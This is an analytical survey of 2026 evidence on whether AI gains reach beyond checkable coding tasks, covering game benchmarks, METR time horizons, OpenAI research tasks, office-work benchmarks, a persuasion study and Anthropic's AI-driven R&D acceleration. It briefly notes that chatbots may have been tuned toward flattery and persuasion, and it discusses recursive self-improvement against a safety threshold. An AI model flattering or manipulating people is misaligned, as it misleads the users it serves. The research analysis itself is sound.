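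Models have also begun to learn from practice. Epoch AI compares a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score when it gets only two games in total. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. These figures may understate what models can learn, because according to an outside audit in July, the game was well constructed but the setup for notes and memory seemed to hold models back.

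Memory settings affect scores here too. When the system summarised its history earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher (almost three objectives), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch AI has also changed the scoring since launch, from an average over the last games to the best of the last two, so the first published scores are not directly comparable with the latest.

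EBR-bench is still better evidence of general progress than ARC-AGI-3. Astra came out nine weeks after Epoch AI published the test, which left little time to train for it. Epoch AI does not distribute its digital version of the game, so a developer would have had to build one to train on. Developers also had little reason to do so, because skill at an obscure board game is worth little to customers.

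Models may have improved at Earthborne Rangers by practicing on other games. Epoch AI's October report on Slay the Spire, a popular card game, and its sequel found that leading models now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, when months earlier they could barely win at all. A model trained on such games might play Earthborne Rangers better without ever having seen it, but this would be transfer between games, which is much narrower than general progress.

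The two benchmarks are strong evidence that the gains are not limited to software, since models improved greatly at games without running code. EBR-bench is moderate evidence that this improvement came from general progress rather than separate training. ARC-AGI-3 adds only a little, because developers had more time and reason to prepare for it. A program can score both benchmarks, so neither is evidence against the view that the gains are limited to tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

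## AI research tasks that need judgement

Earthborne Rangers and the ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed goals, even if the player has to discover them. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an answer is convincing. AI research is a good field for testing whether this judgement improves along with coding, because most projects need both. A program can measure whether training code runs faster, but experienced people have to judge whether an experiment was worth running.

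### METR's longer tasks

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The earlier task set could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

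A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, would have reached about 41 hours by Astra's release in early September. That is close to a working week, but the agreement is loose because METR had established only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

Having people complete such long tasks is slow and expensive. In the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times. Where METR has no reliable measurement, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took to complete the task while checking it for faults.

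Errors in these estimates could change the apparent speed of progress. Suppose experts estimate four-hour tasks correctly but estimate 40 hours for tasks that take 20. A model's horizon might then seem to rise from four hours to 40 in a year, doubling every 3.6 months. It would actually have risen to 20 hours, doubling every 5.2 months.

METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem, so the later steps make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a long task, because a thousand people could each do one. A horizon of a working week is therefore good evidence that agents can sustain a line of work, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a good one.

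### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

METR also gave models tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers design evaluations themselves, so they know what a useful one looks like, though their standards may partly reflect METR's own needs.

Press accounts of the results seem to conflict. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgement. But Newsroom America also quotes METR describing newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar is competent work and a useful evaluation is one that METR would want to run. As quoted, METR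 describes a clear improvement, but only to a marginal pass.

A count of useful designs could miss that improvement, because a model whose designs went from hopeless to nearly good enough would score zero both times. A score of zero is also imprecise. If METR's staff had assessed 20 designs and found none useful, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

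In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already used a test of this kind in September, when it evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. Its five tasks included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which draws on a collection of rated arguments, and a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Experts often disagree about arguments, whereas speedrun results can be judged by training time.

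Disagreement among experts limits the score that any model could achieve. If any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, a model that perfectly predicted the average rating of a large group of experts would correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with a single expert's ratings. A model's score therefore means little without a human score for comparison.

A judgement task such as rating arguments becomes partly checkable once experts have rated enough examples. A program can then compare a model's ratings with the experts' ratings, and a developer can reward the model for agreeing. If the model improved after this training, that would fit the view that gains in each domain come from separate training. Evaluation design is harder to train this way because every new design needs a new assessment.

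Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on complete research projects. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

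This is a good test because the agents could not have found the answers in published papers, but it covers only two projects. Human researchers often fail too. NeurIPS, for example, rejects roughly three-quarters of its submissions. If each of the agents' papers had a one-in-four chance of acceptance, both would be rejected 56% of the time. The study shows that agents can do the engineering without producing acceptable research, but it does not show how far they are from the average researcher.

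### OpenAI's own research tasks

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports how agents performed on real requests from OpenAI's research staff. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Of the successful tasks that would probably have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

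On 18 November, OpenAI updated its figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, this time reporting how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9 for the shorter tasks and 3.6 for the longer ones. These are large gains for seven months, similar in size to Mythos Preview's gains over Opus 4.6 on several coding benchmarks.

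Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those involving launching them and 25% of those involving code that runs finished models and serves them to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

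A simple version of the checkable-task reading predicts almost the opposite, since a program can test serving code but people have to judge whether a report is clear. But the categories may not be comparable. Checking a training run may usually take less time than changing a serving system, and a poor summary is easier to miss than a program that crashes. If OpenAI again left out uncertain outcomes, it also removed many of the tasks on which judgement matters most.

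Researchers seldom ask agents to make the biggest decisions. In September OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of it. A plan is shorter than the code that carries it out, so this share understates how much planning agents do. But OpenAI also says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

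Agents have helped more with faults in research infrastructure. Fewer people came to the office hours where several OpenAI teams helped colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. According to TechRadar, OpenAI still finds agents weak at research judgement and at planning experiments. Agents' work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

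### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates OpenAI's time horizon at 80% success to be 16 minutes. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 times that estimate, and 41 times his equivalent estimate for Google. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

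Naam had to extrapolate the benchmark side of his comparison when he made it. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is 8.8 hours, but the longest 80% horizon on METR's earlier chart was about four hours, for Mythos Preview. He used the rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five ECI points. METR's update suggests that his extrapolation worked well. If the 50% horizon is a working week, the average slope of METR's earlier software tasks implies an 80% horizon of about eight hours, close to Naam's 8.8.

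Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are for a capable newcomer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for one of its own experienced researchers, OpenAI might count a task as less than one hour when METR counts it as eight. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would shrink Naam's gaps to factors of about three and four. But OpenAI's September post refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be much smaller.

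METR's results and OpenAI's November figures both cover agents working alone, so human help does not explain the gap. But researchers who help their agents may find them more capable than the figures suggest. If agents completed 70% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks with occasional help and 35% without it, their time horizon would be more than five times as long with help as without it, assuming METR's usual slope.

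Real work is also messier than METR's original tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. The original tasks involve no other agents, few of them require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Lee adds that goals at work can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether finished work is good. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, so this part of the gap reflects a real weakness in the agents.

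Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on the success rate he chose. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a rough estimate of β, the steepness of the curve, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) are taken as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks. In March the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and 0.15 for the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds, which gives a β of 1. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length reduced the odds by a factor of only 1.6, which gives a β of 0.66.

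| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | about 18 months |

On these estimates, agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those used to fit it. If β had stayed at METR's average of 0.87, the same success rates would imply a doubling every 3.3 to 4 months at both levels, about as fast as on METR's tasks.

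Some real requests are also impossible, because they are ambiguous or a necessary tool is broken. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If one in five is, no agent can do better than 80%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such cases and found that the uncertainty did not change his overall conclusions. But the 50% horizon is a better measure of growth, because impossible requests affect it much less.

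Changes in what researchers delegate could bias the growth rate in either direction. OpenAI reports that its staff now give agents longer and higher-level work. The success rates understate progress if October's four-hour tasks were harder than March's, but overstate it if researchers had learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves.

Naam's claim about the size of the gap is better supported than the claim about its growth. METR's chart might lead a reader to expect an agent at OpenAI to complete half of all week-long tasks. On the October curve, if it extends that far, the figure is about 13%. Even so, researchers value the agents highly. In OpenAI's survey, the median answer was that it would be worth giving up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

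### No improvement or a delay

AI agents' judgement could lag behind their coding because practice at coding does not improve judgement, or because it does but the improvement takes longer to appear. The two explanations lead to different forecasts.

If agents improve on real research at the same rate as on the benchmark, but with a fixed delay, the ratio between the two horizons should stay constant. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's current rate. In spring 2028, agents would then have the same horizon on OpenAI's real tasks as they have on METR's tasks now.

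If agents' judgement does not improve, it will increasingly limit how much their other skills help. For example, a task might require competent engineering and one good decision, which the agent gets right 40% of the time. Better coding can raise the agent's success rate towards 40% but not above it. Success on real tasks would then level off while coding benchmark scores kept rising.

OpenAI's figures do not yet show whether this is happening. In October the 50% horizon was about a working week on METR's tasks and a little over two hours on OpenAI's, a ratio of about 18. If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and OpenAI's every 5, the ratio will be about 34 a year later, whereas a fixed delay would keep it near 18. Another year of data could show which forecast is closer, if OpenAI keeps the same grading and mix of tasks. Anthropic's records could offer a second series, but the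 company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A trend measured only on judgement tasks would be more useful. METR could give every new model the same evaluation-design task and mix the results with designs by people and older models. Graders could then score every design on a scale without knowing its source. At present there are only METR's two descriptions, written a year apart. They are evidence that judgement has improved, but they do not give a rate of improvement to compare with a tenfold rise in time horizons.

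Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Another useful approach would be to measure whether newer models help people make better research decisions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour results after about 4.4 hours. The pilot did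 not test judgement, because a computer can measure how fast a script runs, but the same experiment would test it if experts had to grade the task.

Even a steady delay would not prove that coding practice improves judgement, because the same delay could appear if developers built their coding environments first and paid experts to grade other work later.

METR's results moderately support the view that progress is concentrated in tasks whose results can be checked. Models can finish some week-long technical tasks, but they have only just reached the standard for designing evaluations and are still worse than people at rating arguments. This is evidence against general progress that improves every ability at the same time, but not against general progress that improves judgement later.

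## Office work, persuasion and laboratory work

Most paid work is further from programming than AI research is, but much of it happens on a computer. Some programmers and writers therefore argue that a coding agent is already a general agent. In September 2025 Nathan Lambert predicted in Interconnects that people would come to see coding agents as doing far more than writing code, because running code gives them a new way to use a computer. He had given an agent all his articles and interviews so that it could suggest useful references for new posts.

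In Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, Dean Ball argues that coding agents can also do office work. Ball calls himself a "humanities person", though he learned to code when young. Within a month he had used agents to create, send and track his invoices, collect and analyse every proposed state law on AI, predict US corn yields from climate and satellite data, and watch an art market for something he might buy. He explains that language models are good at controlling a computer through typed commands, instead of clicks, because the commands are text. This lets an agent operate the files and programs that office work depends on. Ball thinks the best agents already meet some definitions of artificial general intelligence.

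### What code can do in a policy review

Ball's review of state legislation is a useful test of the argument. A review of this kind might have six steps.

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Download new bills from the legislatures' websites | Code |
| Find the bills about AI | Code for keywords, reading for bills that use other terms |
| List whom each bill covers and what it requires | Reading, with code to fill in the table |
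| Compare a bill with its previous version | Code |
| Decide whether a vague definition would cover a small start-up | Legal judgement |
| Choose which bills to write about | The writer's aims, and political knowledge that may not be in any file |

Ball himself says that the automated analysis is no substitute for reading a bill he intends to write about. Better coding speeds up only some of the steps. If code takes over a share f of the working time and does that part k times as fast, the whole job becomes

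1 / (1 − f + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose the review takes 20 hours, eight of them spent on downloading, sorting and comparing. An agent that does this part 20 times as fast cuts the total to 12.4 hours, so the review goes 1.6 times as fast. However good the agent's code became, the factor could not exceed 1.7. Invoicing is more routine. If code could take over 90% of the time, the same agent would make the job almost seven times as fast.

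Some of the remaining steps need information that the agent does not have. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI asked why people still write their own emails and looked at some its author had received. To answer a message about a possible job, an AI would need to know whether he was interested. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what the two people had said when they last talked. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but giving it a record of every conversation would raise privacy and security problems that better coding would not solve.

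### Two benchmarks of professional work

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quotation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own version of each (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). Each task takes an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's version with the professional's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

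In autumn 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The odds of a win or tie had risen by a factor of 3.1.

The models could write and run programs, so some of the gain in office work may come from better coding. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its finished files to images and check the layout. It then inspected its work in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The share of its PowerPoint files with very bad formatting fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Coding agents similarly run tests before they finish. But GPT-5 was already a strong programmer, and it rarely checked its office files this way until it was told to.

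AI agents do much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI), a benchmark of 240 complete projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already done the work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

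### Why the scores differ so much

Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, in February 2026.

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Freelance projects, mostly with visual output |
| Average human time | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Much more than necessary | Only what is necessary | Only what is necessary |
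| Grading | AI model with a list of required facts | Experts choose the better version | Experts decide whether a client would accept it |
| Best score | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The length of the projects probably isn't the main reason for the low RLI scores. Models scored much lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, although its developers deliberately made those tasks hard for AI. Within the RLI, too, models do no worse on projects that took the freelancer longer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* therefore rejects time horizons as a summary of the results. Models still fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

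The kind of output matters more. GDPval tasks mostly require text and office documents, which language models handle well. An RLI project may require a video, a 3D model and a set of matching pictures, and the agent has to notice when they are inconsistent.

Context explains some of the difference between APEX-Agents and GDPval, because an APEX agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when they received less context. Agents showed the same weakness in programming on SWE-CoWork, where they had to get requirements from simulated colleagues. Context explains little of the difference between GDPval and the RLI, since both supply everything the agent needs and neither lets it ask questions.

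The grading also inflates GDPval scores. Two experts who judged the same pair of documents agreed only 71% of the time. If there were no ties and the experts were equally reliable on every pair, each would pick the better document about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always worse would still win about 18% of its comparisons. On the RLI, evaluators seldom accept an unfinished video by mistake. They agreed in 94.4% of cases, but nearly every project failed, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree 94% of the time.

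### Newer results on freelance projects

RLI scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5 (15 of 240 projects), 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 (20 projects) and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 (38 projects). The leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, but the 95% interval for 38 successes runs from about 12% to 21%.

Better test conditions account for part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the agent that had produced the work then revised it. But all three new models had these advantages and their scores still differed widely, so the model matters too. Fable 5's lead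 over the other two may be slightly inflated, because it had a budget of $150 per project and they had $50.

The Center ran the models in Claude Code and Codex, adding a tool for operating programs through the screen. This partly supports Ball's argument, because harnesses made for programmers now produce the best results in architecture and animation. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that although agents could already make simple interactive charts, which require only code, such work is a small part of what freelancers do.

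The projects are also hard to check automatically. The Center built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files, and adjusted it until it matched human decisions about older models. Of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, the judge then accepted 43 (17.9%) and people accepted 15 (6.25%), so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were wrong. A developer who used this judge to reward a model in training would mostly be rewarding unacceptable work.

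GPT-5.5's redesign of a bathroom shows how such mistakes arise. It delivered an attractive picture and a crude, malformed 3D model. The picture should have been a view of the model, but GPT-5.5 had made it separately with an image generator. A judge would have to open the 3D file to discover this, and AI models are still bad at operating 3D software.

Automatic judges are bad at grading this work, so progress on it counts against a strict version of the checkable-task reading. But the quality of the work is still low. The Center showed three examples from Fable 5, including the bathroom, and would not have accepted any of them as finished.

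### Legal, financial and administrative work

Scores are much higher on professional tasks with definite answers. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 75.5% on APEX-Agents for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The benchmark has a new version, so this score can't be compared directly with February's 30%. Mercor also published all 480 original tasks, so developers could have practised on them.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, all with verifiable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them. Its average score is 77.4%, so it presumably completes much of the work in many of the tasks it fails. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, running in Claude Code and Codex, pass only three or four fewer tasks.

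As with rating arguments, experts can make judgement tasks like these checkable, for example by listing the facts that a good legal memo must contain. Each profession needs its own paid experts, so high scores in law and finance are consistent both with models being trained separately for each field and with models improving wherever work can be checked.

GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, but call it bad at software engineering. If skill at other work came mainly from skill at coding, the leading model should not be weak at coding. However, "bad" may only mean worse than the other leading models, so this is slight evidence that coding is trained separately from other skills.

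A high score on prepared tasks does not mean a model can do a particular person's job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although two of the six have the highest scores on its capabilities index. One research organisation's work may be unusually demanding, but nobody had simplified these tasks to make them easy to grade.

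The office results are moderate evidence against the view that the gains are limited to software, though they would be stronger evidence if the agents had worked without code. They also moderately support the view that the gains are concentrated in tasks that can be checked automatically, because agents scored lowest on the projects that are hardest to grade that way. But those projects also involve the most visual work, and the benchmarks do not separate the two effects.

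### What adoption by businesses can show

AI could be useful outside software and still be adopted slowly there. Patwardhan and colleagues make the usual argument that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. Software firms already kept every version of their code and tested each change, so an agent's mistakes were easy to catch and undo. An accounts department may have no such safeguards, and could reasonably wait even if the agent were as good at accounting as at coding.

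Epoch AI's essay on email cites a 2025 survey in which 27% of respondents had never deliberately used AI at work. Of these, 58% said that AI tools were not "helpful, required or used" in their work, 14% said they did not understand the tools, and 12% said they did not trust them. Because the most common answer combines whether the tools are helpful with whether employers require them, the survey does not settle whether limited ability kept these people from using AI.

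Growing demand is equally ambiguous evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, reported larger budgets for AI-related projects and a shift in the kinds of work clients wanted. Clients may be ordering different work because AI does the old work well, or because they want to try something new. Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of which of the four readings is right.

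### Persuasion

Persuasion is very different from programming, because an agent in a text conversation has little use for code and no program can tell whether an argument will change a person's mind. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than human experts. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations.

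In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

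| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coached debaters had spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual debater, canvasser or other persuader was reliably better than the AI.

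The fourth experiment measured donations rather than opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence.

Much of the AI's advantage came from speed. It replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, the AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the experiments, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, whether or not the claims were true.

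The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Their claims therefore seem to have been more persuasive on average. The AI did not need an expert's skill at choosing arguments if it could quickly supply many.

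The effects were also mostly short-lived. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. All the conversations were written and between strangers, so a friend or an experienced salesperson might do better than the people in these experiments.

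### Whether developers trained the models to persuade

The result is hard to explain if AI's gains are concentrated in checkable tasks, because AI should then lag on tasks that require judgement. The AI equalled some of the best debaters in the world even without its advantage in speed. Training in persuasion could explain this. Hackenburg and colleagues used six general-purpose models and told them which strategy to follow, such as giving a lot of information. They do not say whether the developers had already trained the models to persuade, and outsiders can't tell.

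A leading developer could easily afford such training. In reinforcement learning, 16 attempts at each of 1,000 conversations would need 16,000 sessions with participants, somewhat fewer than in the four experiments. Sessions in those experiments lasted about 14 minutes and participants earned about £12 an hour, so their pay would come to roughly £45,000. Hackenburg and colleagues kept most of the transcripts private partly because data on which conversations changed people's minds could help someone train a persuasive model.

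Developers may also have unintentionally trained chatbots to be persuasive. They have long tuned chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and people may rate convincing answers highly. According to Interconnects, this tuning to users' reactions, and the flattery it can produce, was the only way chat was still changing in 2025. The models' training data also contained a great many human arguments.

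The experiments show that AI is highly skilled at persuasion, but not that it improved recently. One of the six models was ChatGPT-4o, which is older than the coding agents of late 2025, and the experiments did not measure how persuasion improved from one generation to the next. The checkable-task reading could still be right if AI was already persuasive before the coding gains. The result is strong evidence that AI can match experts at something no program can check, but only weak evidence against the checkable-task reading. It does not show whether the skill came from general progress or from separate training.

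### Help in the laboratory

Unlike coding and persuasion, laboratory work requires manual skill. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve performance on the main laboratory outcome. No published trial has tested newer models in the same way, so it is unclear whether the gains of late 2025 and 2026 extend to laboratory work.

The trial could also have missed a substantial benefit. Suppose half the novices had AI and 5% of the others succeeded. For a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, the success rate with AI would have to be about 20%. The trial would probably not have detected a doubling to 10%.

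Most importantly, the trial measured how much AI helps people, not what AI can do by itself. Even with perfect instructions, a novice who gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time would complete the whole experiment only 11% of the time. A model could therefore be very good at biology and still make little difference to a novice's results. The trial is a reason not to assume that high scores on computer-based tests lead to success in the lab, but it gives almost no evidence for or against any of the four readings.

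## Anthropic's development work: coding agents as an indirect route to general gains

Coding agents can also improve later models indirectly, by speeding up AI development. AI companies run many experiments to find better ways of training models, and most of these require writing software first. If agents write it faster, the company can try more ideas in a year. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how this process could repeat, with each better model taking over more of the work so that its successor arrives sooner and takes over still more. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human help.

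This route does not depend on transfer, so the jump in coding could lead to broader gains even if the jump itself was confined to software. This could happen even if developers have to train every skill separately, because agents could write the practice environments for each new field.

### Why the share of coding matters

Suppose an experiment takes ten working days. A researcher spends five days writing and debugging code, waits three days for a small model to train, and spends two days studying the results and deciding what to try next. An agent that makes the coding ten times as fast reduces those five days to half a day. The whole experiment then takes 5.5 days, which is only about 1.8 times as fast.

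The formula from Ball's policy review, 1/(1 − f + f/k), gives the overall speed-up for other values of f, the share of the work that is coding, and k, the factor by which coding gets faster.

| Share of the work that is coding | Coding 5 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 1.7× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 75% | 2.5× | 3.1× | 4× |
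| 90% | 3.6× | 5.3× | 10× |

If only a quarter of the work is coding, even perfect agents would barely change the pace of research. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. The formula doesn't count what these extra experiments add. But people probably skipped the least promising ideas first, and every extra experiment needs computing power.

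In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. It put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings.

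### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether all this speeds up progress is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

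Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Brinsa, however, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

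Whether the figure is above two matters in practice to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this means progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In August Anthropic publicly reported a speed-up "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it, but the measurements are too imprecise to settle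 the matter.

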